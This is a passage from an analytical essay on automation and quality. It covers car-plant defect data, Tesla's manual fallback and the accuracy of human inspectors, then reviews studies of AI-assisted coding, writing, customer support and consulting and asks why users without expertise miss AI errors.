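Highly automated mass-production plants had 61% more defects per car than equally automated lean ones. So a factory that bought robots and changed nothing else did much worse than the best plants. But the table is also evidence against the idea that automation damages quality. Among mass-production plants, those with more automation had 24% fewer defects. Among lean plants, they had 33% fewer, although very few lean plants had little automation. Over the whole sample, more automation went with fewer defects (a correlation of −0.41).

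A likely reason is that a machine removes variation. A welding robot puts the weld in the same place on the last car of the shift as on the first. A machine repeats a right setting as consistently as a wrong one, so automation raises the defect rate only if settings are often wrong or stay wrong for a long time.

MacDuffie and Krafcik also argue that automation improves performance more in lean plants, but their evidence for this is weaker for quality. The correlation between automation and defects was −0.39 in 21 lean plants and −0.25 in 36 mass-production plants, and a difference of that size could easily be chance in such small groups. Their lean score also includes the share of floor space set aside for final repairs, and a plant may need a large repair area because it makes many defects. This probably exaggerates the relationship between lean organisation and fewer defects, but it cannot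 explain all of it, since the relationship remained after they controlled for buffers.

The study compared plants at a single point in time and did not follow any through a change. By 1993 the gap it had found was much smaller in the United States, where Japanese-owned plants in a later round averaged 56 defects per 100 cars, against 61 at plants belonging to the three big American companies.

Faster plants also tended to make better cars. The correlation between productivity and quality was 0.36, and only six plants combined above-average productivity with below-average quality. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* offers a way to reconcile this with the trade-off between speed and accuracy in inspection, modelled in the last section. Hurrying makes people less accurate within a single task, but better quality raises the throughput of a whole production system because fewer defects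 mean less time spent on repairs and stoppages. DORA's finding that fast software teams also tend to be stable may have a similar explanation. But the car-plant result does not suggest that a plant could keep its quality if it sped up one step and changed nothing else.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla had trouble with heavy automation three decades after GM. It planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, on an unusually automated line, but made only 2,425 in the entire fourth quarter. Tesla reported in its shareholder letter for the first quarter of 2018 that it had temporarily made some automated processes manual or partly automated, including parts of battery-module production, part of the system for moving materials and two steps of final assembly. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake".

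Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June 2018, after adding a simpler assembly line in a large tent. That fits Toyota's view that a company should get the work right by hand before automating it. But Tesla made several changes at once, so the recovery can't be credited to manual work alone. The figures also measure only throughput, so they don't show whether the manual steps produced fewer defects. Tesla described the shift to manual work as temporary and kept most of its robots.

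### How reliable are human inspectors?

Factories have measured inspection for much longer than software teams or offices have. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports error rates of 20 to 30% in most visual inspection tasks. In the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, the rate can be as low as one in a thousand. Inspectors usually miss defects much more often than they reject good items.

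That balance can change when the consequences of a miss are serious. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test of 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. The industry average for catching defective parts is 80%, only slightly lower. If 10 parts in 100 were defective, these inspectors would reject about 40, and more than three-quarters of those would be good. The formula for total time in the last section leaves out false alarms, which would be a serious omission here. The study also found that using the inspectors' own confidence to guide repeat inspections was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

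Pace affects how accurately people inspect, although the experiments are often small. *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) had twelve students look for flaws in patterns of symbols on a screen. About half of the patterns had a flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Six students saw each pattern for a fixed time and were right 85% of the time at half a second and 90% at one second. The other six set their own pace, took 1.1 seconds on average and were right 94% of the time. With one second per pattern, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% when the students had to look for three kinds of flaw instead of one.

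Six people in each group is very few, but other studies support the finding. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, with similar results whatever the product. Schlegel and Beneke also cite a 1982 experiment in which two people inspected the same items at the same time, but only one controlled the speed. That person did better, so controlling the pace seems to help even when it brings no extra time. Slowing down helps only up to a point, because inspectors who have too much time raise more false alarms, as See and colleagues note.

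Inspectors also respond to the quality of the incoming work. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) found that a group of factory inspectors caught a smaller share of faults when fewer items were faulty. They appeared to be aiming for a constant share of defects in what they passed, much like the ideal checker in Lijo's calculation. After twelve weeks the inspectors began to receive faster feedback on their performance, and the percentage of faults they missed fell by half.

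Machines have taken over much of this work. See and colleagues describe them as faster and more accurate than people at repeated physical measurement. When only one item in a million is defective, people can't search for defects effectively, so factories monitor the process instead, a method called statistical process control. If the average diameter of a hole begins to drift, engineers know defects will become more common before they find one.

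Judging blemishes has been harder to automate. In a 1983 test on jet-engine bearings, neither unaided people nor a fully automatic system was effective. In later studies, combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any of them alone. Automated inspection also leaves people watching a machine search for defects instead of searching themselves, and their attention tends to lapse.

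### Where the comparison breaks down

Schlegel and Beneke define inspection as a careful search for differences between an item and a standard. The standard for a drilled hole gives its position, its diameter and the permitted error for each. A report or a program may have only a partial standard. Its totals should add up and its quotations should match their sources, but whether it answers the right question depends on what the reader needs. No gauge could have tested for the music school's unwritten rule about moved lessons. If somebody had written the rule down, the AI tool might well have followed it.

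Each report or program is also meant to differ from the last. Statistical process control works because the thousandth bracket should match the first, so any drift is a warning. A set of consultancy reports has no correct average. Still, every program should run and every cited document should exist, and an automatic test can stop the work when one doesn't, much as the falling metal stopped the loom. The danger is that people will assume work that passes these tests is also sound in ways the tests don't measure.

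Writing a program is closer to designing a car than to assembling one. Copying finished software doesn't introduce defects the way assembling a car can, so the faults come from the design. MacDuffie and Krafcik left engine performance and reliability out of their defect counts because an assembly plant cannot affect them. The best factory evidence on automation and quality therefore concerns how well people and machines carry out a design that somebody else has already tested. Repair also differs, because correcting the billing script once corrects every later invoice, while 600 badly drilled brackets remain scrap.

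Compounding yield applies only loosely to an AI agent that works through 20 steps. Unlike a drill, the agent may go back and correct an earlier mistake, and then more than 82% of its tasks would succeed if each step had a 99% success rate. But one wrong assumption at the third step can also make the remaining 17 useless, even if the agent carries them out perfectly. In that case, counting the steps that look correct would badly overstate the quality of the result.

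The andon cord carries over better than the gauges do, because workers never needed a complete specification to use it. Helper and Henderson point out that Toyota could not specify in advance exactly when a worker should pull the cord, so the company had to rely on workers who understood the process and trusted managers not to punish them for stopping it. Toyota has since adapted jidoka for its own office departments, where much of the work also lacks a measurable standard.

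Toyota says that people must be able to do a job smoothly and correctly by hand, and know what counts as abnormal, before they build a machine to do it. This may be the hardest part of its advice to follow with AI. The office manager had at least sent out invoices by hand for years. Someone who uses AI to write their first program or do their first statistical analysis has no such experience, and may not recognize an abnormal result.

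## How much time AI saves programmers

The measured time saving depends on which stages of the work the researcher counts. In a hypothetical example, a programmer working by hand takes 100 minutes to draft a new feature, 20 to get it through code review and, on average, 10 to repair it after release. With an AI tool, these stages take 40, 50 and 40 minutes. The tool saves 60% of the time on the first draft, but 25% by the time the change is accepted (90 minutes instead of 120). When later repairs are included, it saves nothing, because both methods take 130 minutes.

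The trials described below measured time only until the code passed its tests or the project accepted it. They therefore leave out k, the time it takes to deal with an escaped defect.

### The early trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked 95 developers to build a simple web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. The server only had to pass automatic tests that the developers could see. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that this result, from one short exercise, became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered.

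*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments on developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave a code-completion tool to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and so a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. If working hours stayed the same, the 26% increase means developers spent about 21% less time per task. But the number of completed tasks can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces.

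### Experienced developers who slowed down

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided that problem by setting the tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

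Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. The recorded time covered all the developer's work on a task, including corrections after a colleague's review.

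The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The developers reported their own times, which is a weakness, but other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results.

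Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

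Corrections after review took about as long with AI as without it, and the submitted work looked similar in quality, so the extra time did not come from more faulty code reaching reviewers. These developers seem to have spent time catching the tool's mistakes themselves. In the earlier formula, making and checking (m + v) took longer overall, even before counting any escaped defects.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

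The developers were experts on the code they were changing, so missing expertise cannot explain this slowdown. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Their expertise probably reduced the time AI could save, because someone who already knows which line to change gains little from a draft. A newcomer to the same project might save a lot of time with AI and still miss defects that these developers would have caught. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings in unfamiliar code or on small new projects.

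### Feeling faster

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks had taken about 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the effect of AI. That effect is hard to notice in normal work because nobody does the same task twice, once with the tool and once without. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think they were working faster.

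The programmers didn't know that AI was slowing them down, and this probably affected how they worked. In the recorded tasks where they were free to use AI or not, they used it about 84% of the time.

People sometimes underestimate their gains. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, participants guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured 55.8%. Developers who had only watched a video about the tool gave the same average guess as those who had used it, which suggests the guesses had little to do with experience. Complaints about a tool may also be a poor guide to its benefits. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers using coding agents, some said prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agents saved. Yet engineers who mentioned this or another drawback did not rate their overall productivity lower.

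### The second METR trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe why they no longer trust its results. The raw figures from METR (2026) are much better for AI than those of the first trial:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
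|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they do not establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks the coin flip assigned to manual work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

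Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another task, the first task took an hour of elapsed time or ten minutes of the developer's time, depending on what the researcher wants to measure.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wrote that newer models cause "material acceleration". That is likely, because the tools have improved and developers kept tasks out of the trial when they expected AI to help a great deal. But the size of the effect is unknown, because those tasks were not measured and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be.

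*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. For a rough estimate of how much the missing tasks might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the best cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but nobody can measure the savings on tasks that developers never submitted.

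### Estimates since then

METR's later estimates measure other things. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster, so nobody could hold back a task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large improvement between models, but no group worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

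Earlier that month, METR also estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This measures the company's pace of progress rather than the time its programmers save. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

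METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much time they think AI saves them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample may not be typical, because METR recruited many respondents through personal networks and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

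The gap between speed and value arises partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken 40 by hand. It looks like a saving of 39 hours, but without AI the researcher would never have built the chart. METR (2026) expresses the general pattern as an inequality:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

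People move towards work that AI makes quick, so measuring time saved only on the tasks they do with AI exaggerates the benefit, while measuring only the tasks they would do without it misses useful work that was too slow to attempt before. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, engineers described 44 pieces of work as done only because they had an agent, though one engineer said the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. Counting hours saved on the other 43 would overstate the time freed, although some of that work may have been worth doing.

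### Gains in everyday work

Company records cover far more people than the METR trials, but they usually count finished changes instead of hours. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers through 43 weeks of 2025. For similar amounts of time in code editors and web browsers, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks they did not use it. In weeks of light use, the increase was 21%.

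The study compares engineers with themselves, so differences in skill between heavy and light users cannot explain the result. The increase does not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since it was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' work in weeks when they used AI heavily, so the extra code did not come just from neglecting reviews.

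But the heavy-use weeks were not randomly assigned. An engineer who spends a week tracking down a stubborn bug may use Copilot very little and finish few pull requests, even if Copilot has no effect on productivity. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation. Counting pull requests also treats repairs as output. If a faulty change needs a second pull request to correct it, the engineer appears twice as productive. Holding coding time constant may instead lower the estimate, because it leaves out any hours that Copilot freed for other work.

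A second Microsoft study found a smaller increase from newer tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests over four months in early 2026. These engineers already had access to other versions of Copilot, so the figure does not compare AI with no AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that merging a pull request is not the same as delivering value.

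Even a large cut in coding time may save only a small part of the working week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 484 Microsoft developers who spent 11% of their week writing code. At that share, a tool that halved coding time would save about two hours in a 40-hour week. Another study, which counted debugging and related work as coding, put the share above 60%, so the possible saving depends heavily on which activities the tool speeds up. Gains can also shrink before the software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180%, but find much smaller gains closer to the finished product.

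Studies disagree about who gains most. Peng et al. and Cui et al. found larger benefits for less experienced developers, but Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, found the opposite. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Moving from no AI use to that level was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among senior developers. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, even though the newest users relied on AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

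These estimates are probably too low, because the program sometimes misidentifies code, and they predate most use of coding agents. They also measure the number of commits, not code quality. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers gain more partly because they are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but did not test this. This explanation would fit the contrast with Peng's exercise, where even a beginner could use automatic tests to see whether the code worked.

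The gains for senior developers in the *Science* study do not necessarily contradict METR's first trial, because seniority is different from knowing one project in detail. The senior developers also used AI to work with software libraries that were new to them, where they had less of the detailed knowledge that made METR's developers so fast without AI.

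## Speed and quality in AI-assisted writing, consulting and customer support

Most of the coding trials measured time and relied on automatic tests or a project's reviewers to check quality. Researchers studying office work have more often graded the results as well. In two of the best-known studies, on writing and customer support, the least skilled people gained the most, which is strong evidence against a general rule that speed harms novices. In another experiment, management consultants using AI made large gains on one set of tasks but gave more wrong answers on another.

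### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment from early 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals each did two writing tasks. These took 20 to 30 minutes and resembled the participants' ordinary work in fields such as marketing, grant writing and human resources. They included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were free to use it for the second. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

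Without ChatGPT, the second task took 27 minutes on average. The group with access took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 18% higher. People with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points, while people with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes. First-task grades predicted second-task grades less well in the group with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 in the group without it).

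Participants added little to what ChatGPT produced. A third said they had submitted its first draft unedited, and those who edited it worked for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Participants who spent longer editing did not get better grades, and the finished work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The weaker writers gained because ChatGPT wrote this kind of text better than they did.

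This suggests that novices gain even if they are poor at checking, as long as the tool's defect rate is low enough. In the earlier worked example, the novice working by hand let 10 defective reports in 100 escape. With the tool, the novice caught only a fifth of defects, so the tool could get at most 12.5% of reports wrong without raising that number (0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1). The example assumed 40%. The expert working by hand let only one defective report in 100 escape, so an expert who stopped checking would need a tool with a defect rate of no more than 1% to match that. A tool can therefore raise the quality of a novice's work and lower an expert's, even if both accept everything it produces.

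Noy and Zhang's grades do not cover every kind of defect. The tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so a press release with an invented sales figure could still have scored well. Noy and Zhang say they could not afford to have graders check every claim in open-ended research tasks. They expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs but suspect ChatGPT will still often be useful.

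### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who did not. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

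With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose slightly, so agents did not gain speed by ending chats early.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions reflected the habits of the best agents and spread them to the rest. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. They also seem to have learned from the assistant, because agents who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. The most skilled agents had little to learn from it. Their speed barely changed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, but they followed its suggestions more closely over time.

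A customer's problem may come back after it is marked as resolved. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, measured this at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba by counting customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which is close to counting escaped defects. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 support agents, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year's service. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution.

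Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for agents who took it up, using it in every chat would cut chat time by about 4%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but the share who came back within three days did not change significantly, which suggests that agents were no better at solving their problems. A company that tracked only speed and ratings would have missed this.

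The averages also don't show that the best agents did worse with the assistant. It lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts for the fifth of agents whom customers had rated highest before the trial. Agents at Alibaba handle two or three chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant took longer to return to each one. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well.

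### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" means that AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts.

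About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions asking them to suggest ideas, divide customers into groups, draft a press release and write a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of the questions and worked about 25% faster. On a ten-point scale, answers averaged 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 alone and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the lesson. The weaker half gained more, but the stronger half improved too. Shoe-design specialists who later graded the answers, without knowing who had used AI, found an even larger improvement.

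The other consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed how they should read it. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even with all the material. The researchers had designed and tested the case so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would not, at least without a lot of guidance.

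Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, and the share was about 19 percentage points lower across the two groups with AI. The table adds a calculation of how many right and wrong recommendations each group would produce in 100 hours at its average speed.

| | Correct | Average time | Right answers in 100 hours | Wrong answers in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 135 | 25 |
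| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 137 | 57 |
| GPT-4 and prompt lesson | 60% | 26 minutes | 137 | 92 |

All three groups would produce almost the same number of right answers. The additional recommendations that AI made possible were nearly all wrong.

The consultants with AI saved 7 to 11 minutes each, so both AI groups would break even if each extra defect took just under 50 minutes to fix. A company would surely need longer than that to correct a decision to invest in the wrong brand.

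### Why the consultants did not notice

Bad output was easier to spot when consultants were generating shoe ideas than when they were choosing a brand. A consultant can see that a shoe idea is dull, discard it and ask for ten more. But a wrong choice of brand looks just like a right one, so to find the error, the consultant had to read the interviews closely and redo part of the analysis, which was the work the tool appeared to have done already.

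Good writing made the mistakes even harder to see. Separate graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. The averages were 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the lesson. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The groups using GPT-4 made more mistakes, but a manager who judged the reports by these qualities would have preferred their work.

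The prompt lesson slightly improved the answers about shoes, but consultants who had taken it did worse on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 but no lesson, though this difference was only marginally significant. Still, getting better answers from a tool is evidently a separate skill from recognising when it is wrong.

These consultants were young professionals working in their own field, and the results of those without AI show that most of them could solve the case. The experiment cannot show how often capable people accept wrong AI answers in ordinary work, because the researchers used a single case that they had chosen to expose a weakness in GPT-4.

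### Why support and short writing are favourable cases

A support agent gets quick feedback. If a suggested reply makes no sense, the customer usually complains within a minute or two, and the agent can try something else in the same chat. A consulting client who follows bad advice about a brand may not learn for a year that the advice was bad, and even then may blame the poor results on the economy.

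Support agents and writers also work to familiar standards. Alibaba's agents have a library of standard replies and procedures, and they see the same kinds of problem every day. Most of Noy and Zhang's participants had written similar pieces before. They could tell whether a press release sounded right, which was most of what the graders wanted for that task.

Mistakes in these jobs usually take little time to repair. At Alibaba, an average chat lasts just under eight minutes. If a customer has to come back and the second chat takes as long as the first, fixing the escaped defect takes about eight minutes of an agent's time, compared with ten hours in the worked example. This estimate leaves out the customer's time and any lasting damage, such as a refund sent to the wrong account. Errors were not rare, since 38% of chats led to a repeat contact.

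This explanation predicts that novices will gain less, or even lose, when feedback is slow, standards are unclear and mistakes are expensive. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this prediction. It involved 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya who ran small businesses such as fast-food shops and poultry farms. The researchers gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs an assistant that used GPT-4 to give business advice over WhatsApp. The others received business guides, which almost nobody used.

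On average, the AI assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that initially had below-average results did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while stronger businesses may have done over 15% better. The evidence is better for a difference between the two groups than for the stronger group's gain.

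Weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice. The average entrepreneur got nearly two dozen suggestions and had to decide which to follow. Otis and colleagues found that weaker entrepreneurs were especially likely to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can easily lose money in a business they do not suit. Stronger entrepreneurs found more specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. Choosing among the suggestions was a form of checking, and the weaker entrepreneurs seem to have been worse at it.

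This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The experiment did not vary feedback, standards and the consequences of mistakes separately, so any one of them might matter most. Some owners of the weaker businesses may have had good judgement but lacked money or customers. The assistant gave advice rather than speeding up a fixed task, so the result is more about choosing which advice to accept than about working faster. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) similarly concludes from the experimental evidence that gains depend partly on the user's expertise and ability to evaluate the output.

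### Have newer models moved the frontier?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a current model might well solve the brand case. The version of the consulting study published in March 2026 does not settle this, because it still reports only the 2023 experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the frontier to move, and write that a new model can bring any given task inside it.

Some evidence from legal work suggests that it has moved. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial in which two AI tools improved the overall quality of legal work on most of the tasks tested. The tools were o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. But overall quality can rise while a particular kind of error remains, as the persuasive but wrong brand recommendations showed.

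The flawed employee-turnover models in the study by Ma and colleagues suggest that newer coding agents still do well on some tasks and fail on others that seem similarly hard. As in the brand case, the data looked complete and the result looked good. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the agents made such errors more common.

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined early results across many tasks and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. They found weak evidence that the gains are larger for measures of quantity than of quality. The average is a poor guide to any particular task, because it mixes tasks within AI's capabilities with tasks beyond them.

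### Three times as many books

In experiments, researchers fix the task and choose who takes part, but in a market, easier production also attracts new producers. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines this effect using data on ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. For travel ebooks, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

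The researchers ran 1,000-word samples from about 48,000 of the books through a program that detects AI-written text. It found almost none before 2023, but by 2025 more than half of new books had some. That matches the share they would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in releases. According to the data blog FlowingData, Amazon said its internal figures did not show that much growth, but would not share them.

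Average quality fell as releases increased. Reimers and Waldfogel measure quality mainly by the number of reader ratings a book receives, which closely tracks sales, and adjust for how long the book has been available. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and release date, and their star ratings were also lower. The number of ratings measures demand for a book rather than its defects, and a travel guide with invented bus times could still sell well.

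The average can fall without existing writers getting worse. Suppose 100 new books have 100 readers each, and AI adds 200 more with 40 readers each. The average falls from 100 readers to 60, though the original books have lost no readers. Something similar seems to have happened on Amazon, where the number and popularity of books without AI text stayed roughly stable. Authors who were publishing before these tools appeared released more books than before.

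Most of the gap between books with and without AI text comes from who uses the tools. In a smaller set of categories, more than 40% of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by established authors. Less successful established authors used AI more than their more successful peers. Comparing books by the same author leaves only 35 to 40% of the gap. In 2023, an author's books with AI text received about 35% fewer ratings than the same author's other books. This difference had shrunk by 2025, and Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the change to better technology, because authors' growing experience with AI did not explain it.

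The extra books had some value. Below the 200 most popular new releases in each category and month, the book at any given rank was more popular than the book at that rank before AI, because there were so many more books. The top 200 did not improve. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books with AI text raised consumer surplus, the benefit readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. They assume readers can choose among all the available books without spending any time searching. If readers have to sort through three times as many titles, the true gain is smaller, although star ratings and sales rankings help with the sorting.

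Software has a similar gap between production and use. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total app use.

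## Why users without expertise miss errors

Someone can read every line of a piece of work and still miss its errors. Checking work requires knowing what a right answer would look like, deciding where to look, noticing a fault, judging how much it matters and repairing it. Beginners can fail at any of these steps without realising it. Experts also miss errors, often because they don't check the work.

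### Checking one cell in a spreadsheet

In an invented example, the owner of three shops wants to cut all prices by 10% and asks an AI tool to work out the profit margin of the whole business. The tool builds a spreadsheet with this summary of the past year:

| Shop | Sales | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | $900,000 | $45,000 | 5% |
| Station | $60,000 | $12,000 | 20% |
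| Market | $40,000 | $8,000 | 20% |
| Whole business | $1,000,000 | $65,000 | 15% |

The 15% is a plain average of the three margins above it. The real margin is $65,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 6.5%. If the shops sell the same goods at 10% less and their costs stay the same, the business will lose $35,000 a year.

An accountant would expect a margin close to 5%, because the High Street shop makes 90% of the sales. The owner expects only that the margin will be between 5% and 20%, so 15% seems reasonable.

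The owner still wants to check the spreadsheet. It has several hundred cells, most of them sales figures copied from the tills. The owner compares twenty of these figures with the till records and finds them all correct. An accountant would start with the few cells that contain formulas, especially the one the decision depends on.

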